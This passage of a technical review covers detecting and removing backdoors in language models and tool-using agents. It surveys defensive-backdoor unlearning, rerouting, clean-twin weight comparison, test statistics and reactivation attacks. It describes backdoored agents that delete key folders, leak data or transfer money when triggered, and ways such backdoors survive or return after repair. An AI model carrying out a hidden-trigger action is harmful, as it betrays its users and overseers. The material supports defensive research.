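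Locphylax was tested on models that classify film reviews and add the word "Aha" to the answer when a trigger is present. The trigger was a word, a phrase or a long passage. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %), averaged over the three triggers. Like Locphylax, PDB plants a defensive backdoor, but it leaves that backdoor in the model to suppress the attacker's trigger during use.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
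|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| PDB | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Accuracy on clean reviews did not fall for any of the three models. The three Locphylax figures average 4.41%, the headline result in the paper's abstract. The abstract describes this as an average over multiple benchmarks, but it matches these film-review results alone. The abstract also claims an improvement of 28.1% to 69.3% over existing methods, although fine-mixing was only about 14 percentage points behind Locphylax.

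Locphylax did less well against a sentence-structure trigger that made Llama-3-8B comply with harmful requests, and 23% of attacks still worked. In a test more relevant to agents, which often explain a step before taking it, Lin and colleagues trained two models to begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Locphylax reduced ASR from 96% and 100% to zero, but with only 26 test cases, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

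The defender in these experiments did not know A's trigger or target behaviour, but had clean examples from the task the attacker had poisoned. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender also knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. In their main experiments, both A and B make the model comply with harmful requests. The defender installs B with 200 triggered examples and 200 ordinary refusals, then unlearns it with 200 refusals of requests that contain B's trigger. This took less than nine minutes on one GPU for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

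The next table shows the ASR (%) of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. B's trigger was always a made-up word.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Defensive backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

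BEEAR came closest on the random string, but it reduced the model's conversation score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, while the defensive backdoor raised the score slightly. Refusal training is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of answers as the unlearning step but no trigger. It left far more of each backdoor in place, so installing and unlearning B seems to have contributed to the removal, although the full procedure also involved more training.

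ASR was 3% or less on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but Mistral's conversation score fell by about 0.5 points. Harmful requests in a biblical style succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on models without a biblical backdoor, so an unusual style can get past a model's refusals on its own. Some of the reduction in ASR for the Shakespearean trigger may therefore come from better refusals in general.

An experiment on school mathematics gives much better evidence than a low ASR that the model behaved normally again, which is the first condition of a repair. Both backdoors made the model give wrong answers. After the defender unlearned B, Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% on problems without a trigger.

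The method worked poorly when A and B had different aims. Iwahana and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor for harmful requests by unlearning one that added an insult to ordinary answers. A's ASR fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but rose from 83% to 84% on Mistral. B's ASR was 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who tested only B would have thought the method had worked.

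This appears to contradict the Locphylax results, where the defensive response was unrelated to the attacker's. This may be because the insult experiment installed A and B in the same training run, so B had no existing backdoor to overwrite. Another possible reason is that the two backdoors acted on different prompts, harmful requests and ordinary ones, whereas Locphylax used film reviews for both. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also proposes a defence of this kind for instruction-tuned models.

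### Which backdoors disappear together

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same model and unlearned them one at a time. The backdoors formed four classes of two: switching the text to French or German, making its tone positive or negative, changing it to upper or lower case, and producing a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

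Each unlearning run lasted 20 updates, on about 20,000 passages of web text. Around 200 of these contained the trigger, followed by the original continuation instead of the target behaviour. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the ASR of all the backdoors unchanged, so clean training alone does not explain the transfer in the other runs.

On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also removed the French one, but unlearning "Bob" hardly affected it. The fixed sentences were the most resistant, and their ASR stayed close to 100% after unlearning any backdoor from another class. Even the two fixed sentences did not affect each other equally. Unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors, so transfer was stronger in that direction. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether a backdoor involves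 a fixed sentence or a general change in behaviour.

A coding agent's upload command could fall on either side of this distinction. The command may contain the same address every time, like a fixed sentence, but the agent also has to choose the right file and tool.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what the different runs changed inside the model. Let *dᵢ* be the average change in component *i*'s activation when the defender unlearns A directly, and *d*′*ᵢ* the change when the defender unlearns B. Both averages come from prompts with A's trigger, and the components are attention heads and MLPs. The distance between the two runs is

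Σ |*dᵢ* − *d*′*ᵢ*|.

Suppose that unlearning A changes three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A run that changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0 has a distance of 0.2, while one that changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6 has a distance of 1.1. The first run should do more to remove A.

The measurements broadly fit this account. A's ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 on four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on two Gaperon models. But a defender can't use this measure to choose B, because calculating it requires A's trigger. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two runs could have a small distance between them and still change the model in different ways.

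The Gaperon models offer a test closer to a defender's situation. Their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Unlearning one of the later additions, the lower-case backdoor, also reduced the ASR of the two older ones, so the effect of unlearning can transfer to backdoors planted earlier in training.

The main weakness of this study is that its triggers are similar. A model that learns to ignore one group of three rare words may learn to ignore such groups in general. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis and found that unlearning the positive-text backdoor still weakened the French one, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-text one. They tried only this pair, and had not expected it to show strong transfer. In other tests, transfer increased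 with the learning rate and with the share of training passages that contained the trigger.

### The same procedure on an agent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure on Qwen3-8B in AgentDyn, an environment where an agent handles simulated files, email, calendars and bank accounts. The simulator checks the state of these accounts and files, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent has actually deleted the file or sent the money.

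The triggers were a city or a range of network addresses in the system prompt, or a user request in a particular language or in formal wording. There were seven target behaviours, including deleting a folder of security keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Any trigger could go with any behaviour. The agent also learned to write a fixed phrase before the malicious action, such as "Language trigger detected!" The share of triggered tasks in which this phrase appears is the study's measure of trigger recognition. Each experiment had up to three phases:

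1. Install A, using equal numbers of poisoned and ordinary trajectories.
2. Install B, which has a different trigger and a different target behaviour from A.
3. Unlearn B. In the task-following version, the agent learns to complete the user's task as if B's trigger were absent. In the refusing version, it writes the recognition phrase, declines the malicious action and then continues with the task.

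The paper describes B as a backdoor with a harmless response, but in the experiments B's target behaviour came from the same list as A's. That list includes bank transfers, and a real defender would choose something safer.

Huang and colleagues give two sets of rules for classifying what had happened to A by the end of the second phase. One is based on which backdoor's action A's trigger sets off, and the other on the standard rates.

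| Outcome for A | Rule based on actions | Rule based on standard rates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | A's action in more than 15% of cases | ASR of 50% or more |
| Rerouted | B's action in more than 15% of cases | ASR of 5% or less, recognition of 50% or more |
| Erased | A's action in 5% or less, and no rerouting | ASR and FTR below 5% |
| Partial | Anything else | Anything else |

According to the main text, every result figure uses the rule based on actions, but the appendix with the full set of experiments uses the rule based on standard rates. This matters because, under the second rule, a backdoor that still works 40% of the time is only "partial", and a backdoor can count as "rerouted" even if its trigger produces the recognition phrase but no malicious action.

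There were 115 valid experiments, with the following results after the second phase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Share where B installed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 | 19 |
| Persistent | 15 | 15 |
| Partial | 10 | 10 |
| B failed to install | 15 | Excluded |

The abstract gives the erased share as about 56% "across 115 experiments", but this figure and the 44% in which A remained detectable are shares of the 100 experiments in which B installed successfully. As shares of all 115, they would be 49% and 38%. Leaving out the 15 failed installations is reasonable, because a defender who knows B's trigger would notice that B wasn't working and could try again.

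Installing B was therefore not enough, but unlearning it had a larger effect. A's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the task-following version and in 14 of 18 with the refusing version. B's own ASR fell to between 0% and 2% in all 40 runs. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by about 4 percentage points in the task-following runs. The untouched model completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the type.

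These runs do not show how often unlearning removes a backdoor that has survived installation. Huang and colleagues note that the runs are skewed towards cases where A was not persistent, so A was already weak or absent in many of them. Most of the individual rates are also based on 16, 26 or 40 tasks. On the 16 banking tasks, an ASR below 5% means that no attack succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

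The task-following version looks better than the refusing one, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The difference may be because the refusing version teaches the agent to keep recognising B's trigger, which leaves more of the backdoor's mechanism in use. Recognition stayed at 100% in the three models checked for it.

### Rerouting

In the text experiments with Locphylax, A's trigger began to produce B's answer before unlearning corrected both. In an agent, this rerouting can be dangerous. If B's action is a money transfer, an attacker who uses A's trigger may cause a transfer instead of deleting a folder. An ASR that counts only deleted folders would then fall to zero, even though the trigger still caused a harmful action.

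A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. These takeovers were more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages.

| Triggers of A and B | Rerouted cases | Average rate of B's action (%) | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 10 | 58 | 6 |
| Different types | 9 | 23 | 2 |

For triggers of different types, the median rate of B's action was zero, so in most of those cases the agent wrote the phrase but did not carry out B's action. The opposite error occurred in some cases classed as erased, where the phrase had disappeared but A's trigger still set off B's action.

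A never persisted when A and B had triggers of the same type, but such triggers also shared a recognition phrase. For every language trigger, for example, the agent learned to write "Language trigger detected!" before acting. If the agent learned to go from trigger to phrase and then from phrase to action, installing B would change what followed the phrase for every language. The shared phrase might explain the result entirely. A real attacker would have no reason to use the defender's phrase, so a defender who installed several backdoors with different types of trigger might still not remove the attacker's.

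### Several unknown backdoors at once

An attacker might plant more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four into the same model and then installed an unrelated B. This erased the original backdoor in 28 of 78 pairings of an original with a B (36%), compared with 56% when the model had only one original backdoor. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were partial or rerouted.

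They then tested two forms of unlearning. In the realistic one, the defender knew none of the original triggers and unlearned only B. Afterward, the ASR of the original backdoors was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In the other, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, without installing B. Across 60 pairings of the unlearned backdoor with another in the same model, this also removed the other backdoor in 52 (87%). The 87% figure is more prominent in the paper, but it applies only when the defender has already found a trigger.

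How much unlearning one backdoor weakened the others depended on which one the defender unlearned. Unlearning the one triggered by network addresses helped least, and in one model, a backdoor that sent money after a request in French still worked every time afterwards. When a model had two backdoors, unlearning one cleared the other in only four of six cases, but when it had three, unlearning any one cleared both of the others, so the results do not get steadily worse as the number of backdoors grows.

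The attacker's trajectories also affected how long a backdoor lasted. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had kept an ASR of 54% to 77% after B was installed. When they planted the same five with trajectories from a different teacher model, installing B erased four of them. Both versions started with an ASR of 100%, so, as with the coding agents studied by Zhan and colleagues, the initial ASR did not predict how durable a backdoor would be.

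### Traces inside the repaired agent

An agent that behaves normally on triggered tasks may still register the trigger. Huang and colleagues looked for traces of the trigger in an agent that transferred money when the user connected from certain network addresses. They used J-lens, a method that estimates which output words the activations at each layer favour. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the repair, the agent completed the user's task normally, and words from the normal answer dominated the final layers. However, some trigger-related words were still among the ten most strongly favoured at intermediate layers.

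The presence of trigger-related words does not show that the model has detected the trigger. Before the repair, these words were also prominent when the address was harmless, until the final layer, where the agent shifted to a normal answer. A fairer test would compare triggered and harmless addresses after the repair, but the published example shows only a triggered address and covers a single agent. The lens was also fitted on the backdoor and unlearning data, which could make such words more likely to appear.

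### How far the agent results can be trusted

The text studies compared the procedure with further training that involved no defensive trigger. Huang and colleagues report no such control. They did fine-tune a model on ordinary trajectories alone, but that model had no backdoor, and they used it to show how training affects utility.

This gap matters because half the trajectories in the second phase were ordinary ones, so the models also received a lot of clean training. If the datasets were the same size in each phase, the later phases had roughly 1,700 to 2,000 updates each, at a learning rate of 0.00003. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude limit of about 0.05 to 0.06 on how far a weight could move. This is several times the limit for the web agents, whose backdoors survived clean training, and about a third of the limit for the coding agents, whose backdoors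 mostly did not. Clean training could therefore account for some of the 56 erased backdoors. A control run of the same length, without trigger B, would show how many.

The recognition phrases may also have made transfer easier. Every backdoor taught the agent to announce a detected trigger and then carry out a "hardcoded task", in a similar format but with different wording for each type of trigger. When the agent learned to stop doing this for B, it may have learned to stop doing it in general. An attacker's backdoor would probably run the malicious command without an announcement, so the defender would have no announcement to unlearn. Training the same backdoors without the phrases would test whether the phrases helped, but researchers would then need another way to measure recognition.

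The experiments also used one model and one test environment, and all the triggers were in the system prompt or the user's request. The suspect coding agent's trigger is instead in a file it opens, possibly after many steps.

The procedure takes little enough compute that the company with the suspect coding agent can try it on a copy of the model. B's target behaviour should be a harmless command, in case A's trigger starts to activate it. The company should put B's trigger in files and tool results as well as in requests, and unlearn B with trajectories in which the agent completes the task. If the company has already found the upload command in a network log, it could make B's target behaviour the upload of a dummy file to its own test server. B's target behaviour would then be closer to A's, which made a large difference in the text experiments.

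## How to check whether the backdoor is gone

Nearly every attack success rate (ASR) reported for a removal method comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. They knew the trigger, so they could insert it into test prompts and count how often the target behaviour appeared. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure ASR. If they don't know the target behaviour either, they cannot measure the false trigger rate (FTR).

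Suppose the company repairs its suspect coding agent, runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful action. If none of the tests contained the trigger comment, an agent whose backdoor still works every time would give the same result as a fully repaired one.

### Substitutes for the missing trigger

The defender can search for a trigger, plant a test backdoor to see whether the repair removes it, or compare the suspect model with one trained the same way on clean data. A bad result from any of these checks is more informative than a good one.

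| Substitute | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | Some input makes the model misbehave | The search found no such input, but one may exist |
| Planted test backdoor | The repair doesn't work reliably on this model | The repair can remove this particular backdoor |
| Comparison with a clean twin | Training changed the suspect model more than expected | Any backdoor left no unusual change of the kind measured |

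The defender should search for triggers before the repair, because even a poor repair may weaken the signals the search relies on. They can then test the repaired model on every string the search found. They should also try the strings on a clean model, since some strings make any model misbehave. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most earlier detection work concerned image classifiers, and that those methods may be hard to apply to language models because the number of possible inputs is so large.

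A defender can test a repair by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model. They repair the copy without using that trigger, then measure the trigger's attack success rate (ASR). If the test backdoor survives, the defender has little reason to expect that the repair removed the attacker's backdoor.

Unlearning a backdoor that the defender installed does not show that the original backdoor is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied search agents in which the backdoor was in the retriever, a separate model that chooses which documents the agent reads. In one experiment, the defender installed a second backdoor that made every query with a new trigger retrieve the same document, then unlearned it. On 512 training pairs, the share of triggered queries that retrieved this document rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted. Iwahana and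 colleagues got a similar result when they unlearned insult backdoors in chat models.

A repair may remove a weak test backdoor but leave a stronger backdoor working, even if both started with an ASR of 100%. The defender could plant several test backdoors of different strengths, but would still not know how strong the attacker's is compared with them.

### Comparison with a clean twin

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) compared backdoored tool-calling agents with clean twins, which were trained from the same base model with the same procedure but without the poisoned examples. The table shows some results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous, and BBQ measures social bias.

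| | 4B, clean twin | 4B, backdoored | 8B, clean twin | 8B, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 benchmarks | 44.9 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.0 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| BBQ | 76.6 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| Largest weight drift | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

The benchmarks did not separate the backdoored models from the clean ones. Average scores differed by 0.6 points, with the backdoored model ahead at one size and behind at the other. The backdoored 8B model scored 7.7 points lower than its clean twin on BBQ, but Pallakonda and colleagues had only one twin of each size and could not rule out chance. On a coding benchmark, the clean 4B model scored 11.1% and the backdoored one 30.0%, so a defender who treated a low score as a warning sign would have rejected the clean model.

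Weight drift did separate them. For each weight matrix, Pallakonda and colleagues compared the values before and after fine-tuning with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

*D* = max over *v* of |*F*(*v*) − *F*₀(*v*)|,

where *F*(*v*) is the share of the fine-tuned weights that are no larger than *v*, and *F*₀(*v*) is the same share for the base model. They took the largest *D* in each model. It was 2.20 times as large in the backdoored 4B model as in its twin, and 1.46 times as large in the 8B model. The gap remained when they compared the models after the same number of training updates. A comparison of internal activations was less useful, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.20.

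No fixed threshold would have worked for both sizes, because the clean 8B twin had drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model. The defender therefore needs a twin of the same model, and training one requires knowing the supplier's procedure and having similar clean data. A supplier could misreport the procedure, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how inaccurate the report can be before the comparison fails. With several twins, the researchers could have measured how much drift varies between clean training runs.

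The comparison also applies to the model as the supplier published it. A repair changes the weights again, so extra drift after a repair could come from the repair itself. To use the comparison after a repair, the defender has to put the twin through the same repair.

### Scoring the agent's actions

Once the tester has the trigger or a substitute for it, the next step is to run the repaired agent in an isolated copy of its working environment, with fake passwords and no access to real systems. The tester should score the agent's tool calls and their effects, not its replies. Scoring replies can miss an agent that answers correctly after using a tool that leaks the user's text, as in the translation example. It can also wrongly flag an agent that says it will send a file but doesn't.

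Huang and colleagues checked the state of accounts and files after each task, which avoids both errors for deletions and bank transfers. But an upload leaves the local files unchanged, so a test of the coding agent must also record network traffic.

Next, the tester should vary the trigger's position and wording. When Zhan and colleagues tested repaired coding agents, the position of the comment had a large effect on the ASR. The trigger could also be in the system prompt or a tool result, so changing only the user's request is not enough. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that slightly altered triggers could reactivate backdoors that earlier defences had left dormant.

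Some triggers do not depend on wording. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and it made the model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, classifying news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. Tests that only rephrase a short prompt would also miss it. An agent's input grows with every step, so the tests should include trajectories as long as those the agent will produce in use.

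The tester should also look for any harmful action, not just the original one, because a repair can leave the trigger causing a different one. The coding agent's tests could cover uploads, deletions, changes to access rights, new software packages and edits to files unrelated to the task.

A list like this is never complete. To catch actions missing from it, the tester can run each task with and without the suspected trigger and compare the commands, changed files and network addresses. Two runs of the same task often differ anyway, so the tester also needs to compare pairs of runs without the trigger to see how much variation is normal.

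Runs without the trigger also give the target ASR for a repair. Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a masked diffusion model comply with harmful requests. The suspect model complied with 89% of 100 requests when the trigger was present and with 18% of the same requests when it was absent. They attribute the 18% to the model's ordinary tendency to comply, not to the backdoor. A perfect repair would therefore leave an apparent ASR of about 18%. A repair that cut the rate to zero would also have made the model refuse more often, which may be welcome but is not evidence of better removal.

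### Checking that the agent is useful again

A low ASR may mean only that the model has stopped producing one exact output. Suppose a backdoor trigger makes a chat model reply "I cannot help with that" to ordinary questions. If the repaired model replies "We are unable to assist" instead, a test for the original sentence will count the attack as failed, although the trigger still prevents the model from answering. Kim and colleagues' test for an exact fake key had the same weakness.

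A better measure compares how often the model does its job with the trigger and how often it should. Let *G*ₜ be the share of triggered cases that the repaired model handles properly, and *G*₀ the share of clean cases that the suspect model handled properly before the repair. The share of good behaviour that is still missing is

1 − *G*ₜ/*G*₀.

The hypothetical coding agents introduced at the beginning show how much this can differ from ASR. The suspect agent completed 62 of 100 clean tasks, so *G*₀ is 62%.

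| | ASR (%) | Triggered tasks completed (%) | Good behaviour still missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 96 | 2 | 97 |
| Repair A | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Repair B | 2 | 8 | 87 |
| Repair C | 0 | 5 | 92 |

The measure doesn't distinguish Repair B, which damaged the agent on all tasks, from Repair C, after which the trigger still stops the agent from working. To tell them apart, the tester needs the number of clean tasks the agent completed after each repair, which was 9 for B and 62 for C.

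Using this measure also requires deciding what counts as good behaviour. Automated tests can check this for a software repair, but researchers often use another language model to judge open-ended answers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) did this for 218 instructions, asking the judge for a yes-or-no verdict. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of normal answers, even a perfectly repaired model would have a measured ASR of 5%, so the tester should check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

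Finally, the tester should measure how the repair has changed ordinary behaviour. To detect changes in refusals, the tester needs both harmful requests, which will show whether the agent now refuses too little, and harmless ones, which will show whether it now refuses too much. ELBA-Bench, a benchmark for backdoor attacks cited in Li and colleagues' survey, criticises earlier evaluations for relying too heavily on ASR and adds clean accuracy and FTR.

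A loss of utility after a repair is hard to interpret unless the same repair is also applied to a model without a backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight defences to backdoored image classifiers and to twins trained on practically no poisoned data. With seven of the defences, the twins lost between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points of accuracy, although they had no backdoor. The eighth left most of its twins unusable. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored models by 2.10 points and that of the twins by 0.13, so most of that loss would not have occurred in a clean model.

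An increase in utility after a repair can also be misleading, because it may come from the extra training and have nothing to do with the backdoor. Some of the backdoored classifiers in a widely used benchmark had been undertrained because of one setting, and fine-tuning appeared to improve them. Xu and colleagues found that it also improved undertrained clean counterparts, by 1.84 points in one test. When they corrected the setting, the gain became a loss of 0.78 points. The small gains of the 3B and 7B coding agents after clean fine-tuning could have the same cause.

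The control for the coding agent would be to apply the same repair to a clean agent of similar size and training. If the suspect agent's score then falls from 62% to 58% and the clean agent's from 65% to 61%, the repair itself could account for the whole loss, and a gentler repair might avoid it.

### How many tests are enough

Even with the right trigger, a clean result does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose the agent takes the harmful action with probability *p* on each triggered test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful action in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

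(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Wang and colleagues used 100 prompts for each setting, so *n* = 100 and *p* is 2.95%. A true rate of about 3% would still produce a perfect score in one test series out of 20. With the 218 instructions in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, the bound would be 1.4%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported an ASR of 0% on 512 images per setting, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 tests with no harmful actions.

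A rate of 2% or 3% may be acceptable for a model that answers one question at a time. An agent may face the trigger repeatedly, because a comment it has read stays in its context for the rest of the task. If each of *k* steps carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Risk per triggered step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
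| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% |

If the model acts harmfully on 2% of triggered steps, a task with 30 such steps has about a 45% chance of at least one harmful action. At 3%, the highest rate compatible with a perfect score on 100 tests, the chance is about 60%.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true because all the steps in a task share the same files, instructions and earlier actions. If the backdoor worked at every step in 2% of tasks and never in the others, the average risk per step would still be 2%, but 2% of tasks would contain a harmful action rather than 45%.

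In a less extreme case, 10% of tasks carry a 20% risk at each step and the rest carry none. The average is again 2% per step, and about 10% of 30-step tasks contain a harmful action. But an attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable can choose those, and would succeed almost every time.

Dependence can also make the risk higher than the formula gives. If no task had more than one harmful action, a 2% risk at each of 30 steps would affect 30 × 2% = 60% of tasks. An average risk of 2% per step could therefore affect anywhere from 2% to 60% of tasks, depending on how the harmful actions cluster.

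Running complete tasks avoids this problem. If the agent completes 300 independent triggered tasks without a harmful action, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1% per task, however the risk is distributed across steps. To support the same claim for 30-step tasks, single-step tests would need to show that the risk is at most about 0.034% per step, which would take roughly 8,900 tests without a failure. The 300 complete tasks contain about 9,000 steps, so they take a similar amount of computation, but the result doesn't assume that steps are independent.

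The tests must also be independent. Running ten trajectories ten times each gives less information than running a hundred different trajectories. If the outcome depended entirely on the trajectory, the tester would have only ten independent results, and a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of 26%. Repeating a prompt adds no information when the agent always chooses the most probable token, since it will give the same answer each time.

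Varying the trigger also leaves fewer tests for each version of it. Suppose a tester divides 100 tests equally among five wordings of the comment and sees no upload. The bound is 3% for the average over the five wordings but 14% for any one of them, because each wording has only 20 tests. None of these bounds applies to a trigger the tester did not include.

### Trying to bring the backdoor back

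A repaired model may pass all these tests and still contain enough of the old backdoor for a little training to restore it. This matters because companies often train a model further after they receive it, and may use some outside data. Researchers test for reactivation by training the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measuring how fast the backdoor returns. Any model can learn a backdoor from enough examples, so the test needs a comparison with a model that never had one.

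Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained repaired models for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. Every repair method that did not use the true trigger had reduced ASR to a low level, but retraining quickly restored the backdoor in every case. After retraining, average ASR was about 82% for a leading pruning method and 85% for a leading fine-tuning method, while ASR stayed low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor.

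It also stayed low in models that the researchers had repaired by training on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. This is the image equivalent of overwrite training, so knowing the trigger seems to make a repair more durable as well as easier. Min and colleagues looked for the reason on the straight line between the repaired weights θᵣ and the suspect weights θₛ,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θᵣ + αθₛ,

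where α runs from 0 to 1. Training with the true trigger had moved the model further from the backdoored one along this path than the other repairs had. Retraining then had further to go to restore the backdoor.

Min and colleagues used this finding to design a repair called PAM. It calculates its updates at points between the two models, which pushes the repaired model further from the suspect one. In their tests, PAM kept ASR low after retraining. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeated this kind of test on vision transformers, a newer type of image model. PAM protected against some older attacks but not others, and most other methods failed. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, left an average ASR of 12.48% after the reactivation attempt.

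An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Min and colleagues trained a separate network to make small changes to images that had the same effect as retraining. The first version also fooled a clean classifier, which showed that it was partly exploiting ordinary weaknesses rather than the old backdoor, so they added a penalty to make the attack specific to models that had once been poisoned. Anyone who tests a language model with altered triggers also needs a clean model for comparison, because those triggers could exploit ordinary weaknesses too.

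The closest evidence on large generative models comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues' study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They repaired one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and then trained it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. For two earlier pruning methods, as few as 50 examples restored a high ASR. For the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, ASR rose much more slowly.

OrthoPurify compares the directions in which the suspect model's weights changed during fine-tuning with those from a brief training run on clean data. It then removes the few directions that have no counterpart in the clean run. The earlier defences that Yang and colleagues examined kept at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along these directions, while OrthoPurify kept at most 17%. This would explain why the backdoor returned more easily after pruning.

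One of the two pruning methods had not removed the backdoors before retraining. It left an ASR of 60% for one attack and 51% for the other, so its high ASR after retraining is not surprising. The other method, fine-pruning, had reduced ASR to 0.6% and 3.7%, so it is the better example of reactivation. OrthoPurify made the backdoor harder to restore than pruning did, but the test didn't include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it is unclear whether the repaired model was as resistant as a clean one.

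Literature searches, which were not exhaustive, found no test of this kind on text-only language models or on agents that call tools. The closest work on text concerns unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget particular knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which developers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and then test it on the others. If the others return too, the model had not lost them. According to the paper, Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that then-current methods had recovery rates above 88% after such retraining.

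A similar division would help in a test of backdoors, but it would not replace the clean control. Learning one set of facts should not teach a clean model an unrelated set, so if a model retrained on the first set also recovers the second, that is direct evidence that it still had the knowledge. But a backdoor is a general rule, so a clean agent that learns to upload passwords after reading a comment in one project may do the same in another.

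If an agent's trigger is unknown, the defender would have to run the test on a planted backdoor. They could install one in a copy of the suspect agent, repair the copy without using the trigger, and then train both the copy and a clean agent on the same small number of poisoned trajectories. If the copy reached an ASR of 90% after 50 trajectories and the clean agent needed 500, the repair would have left much of the backdoor's mechanism in place. If both needed about 50, the backdoor's quick return would not be evidence of a poor repair. As with any planted backdoor, the result might not apply to the attacker's backdoor.

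Some results from Cui and colleagues and from Zhan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can strengthen a weakened backdoor without any new poisoned data. A test result therefore applies only to the exact weights tested, and each later round of training requires new tests.
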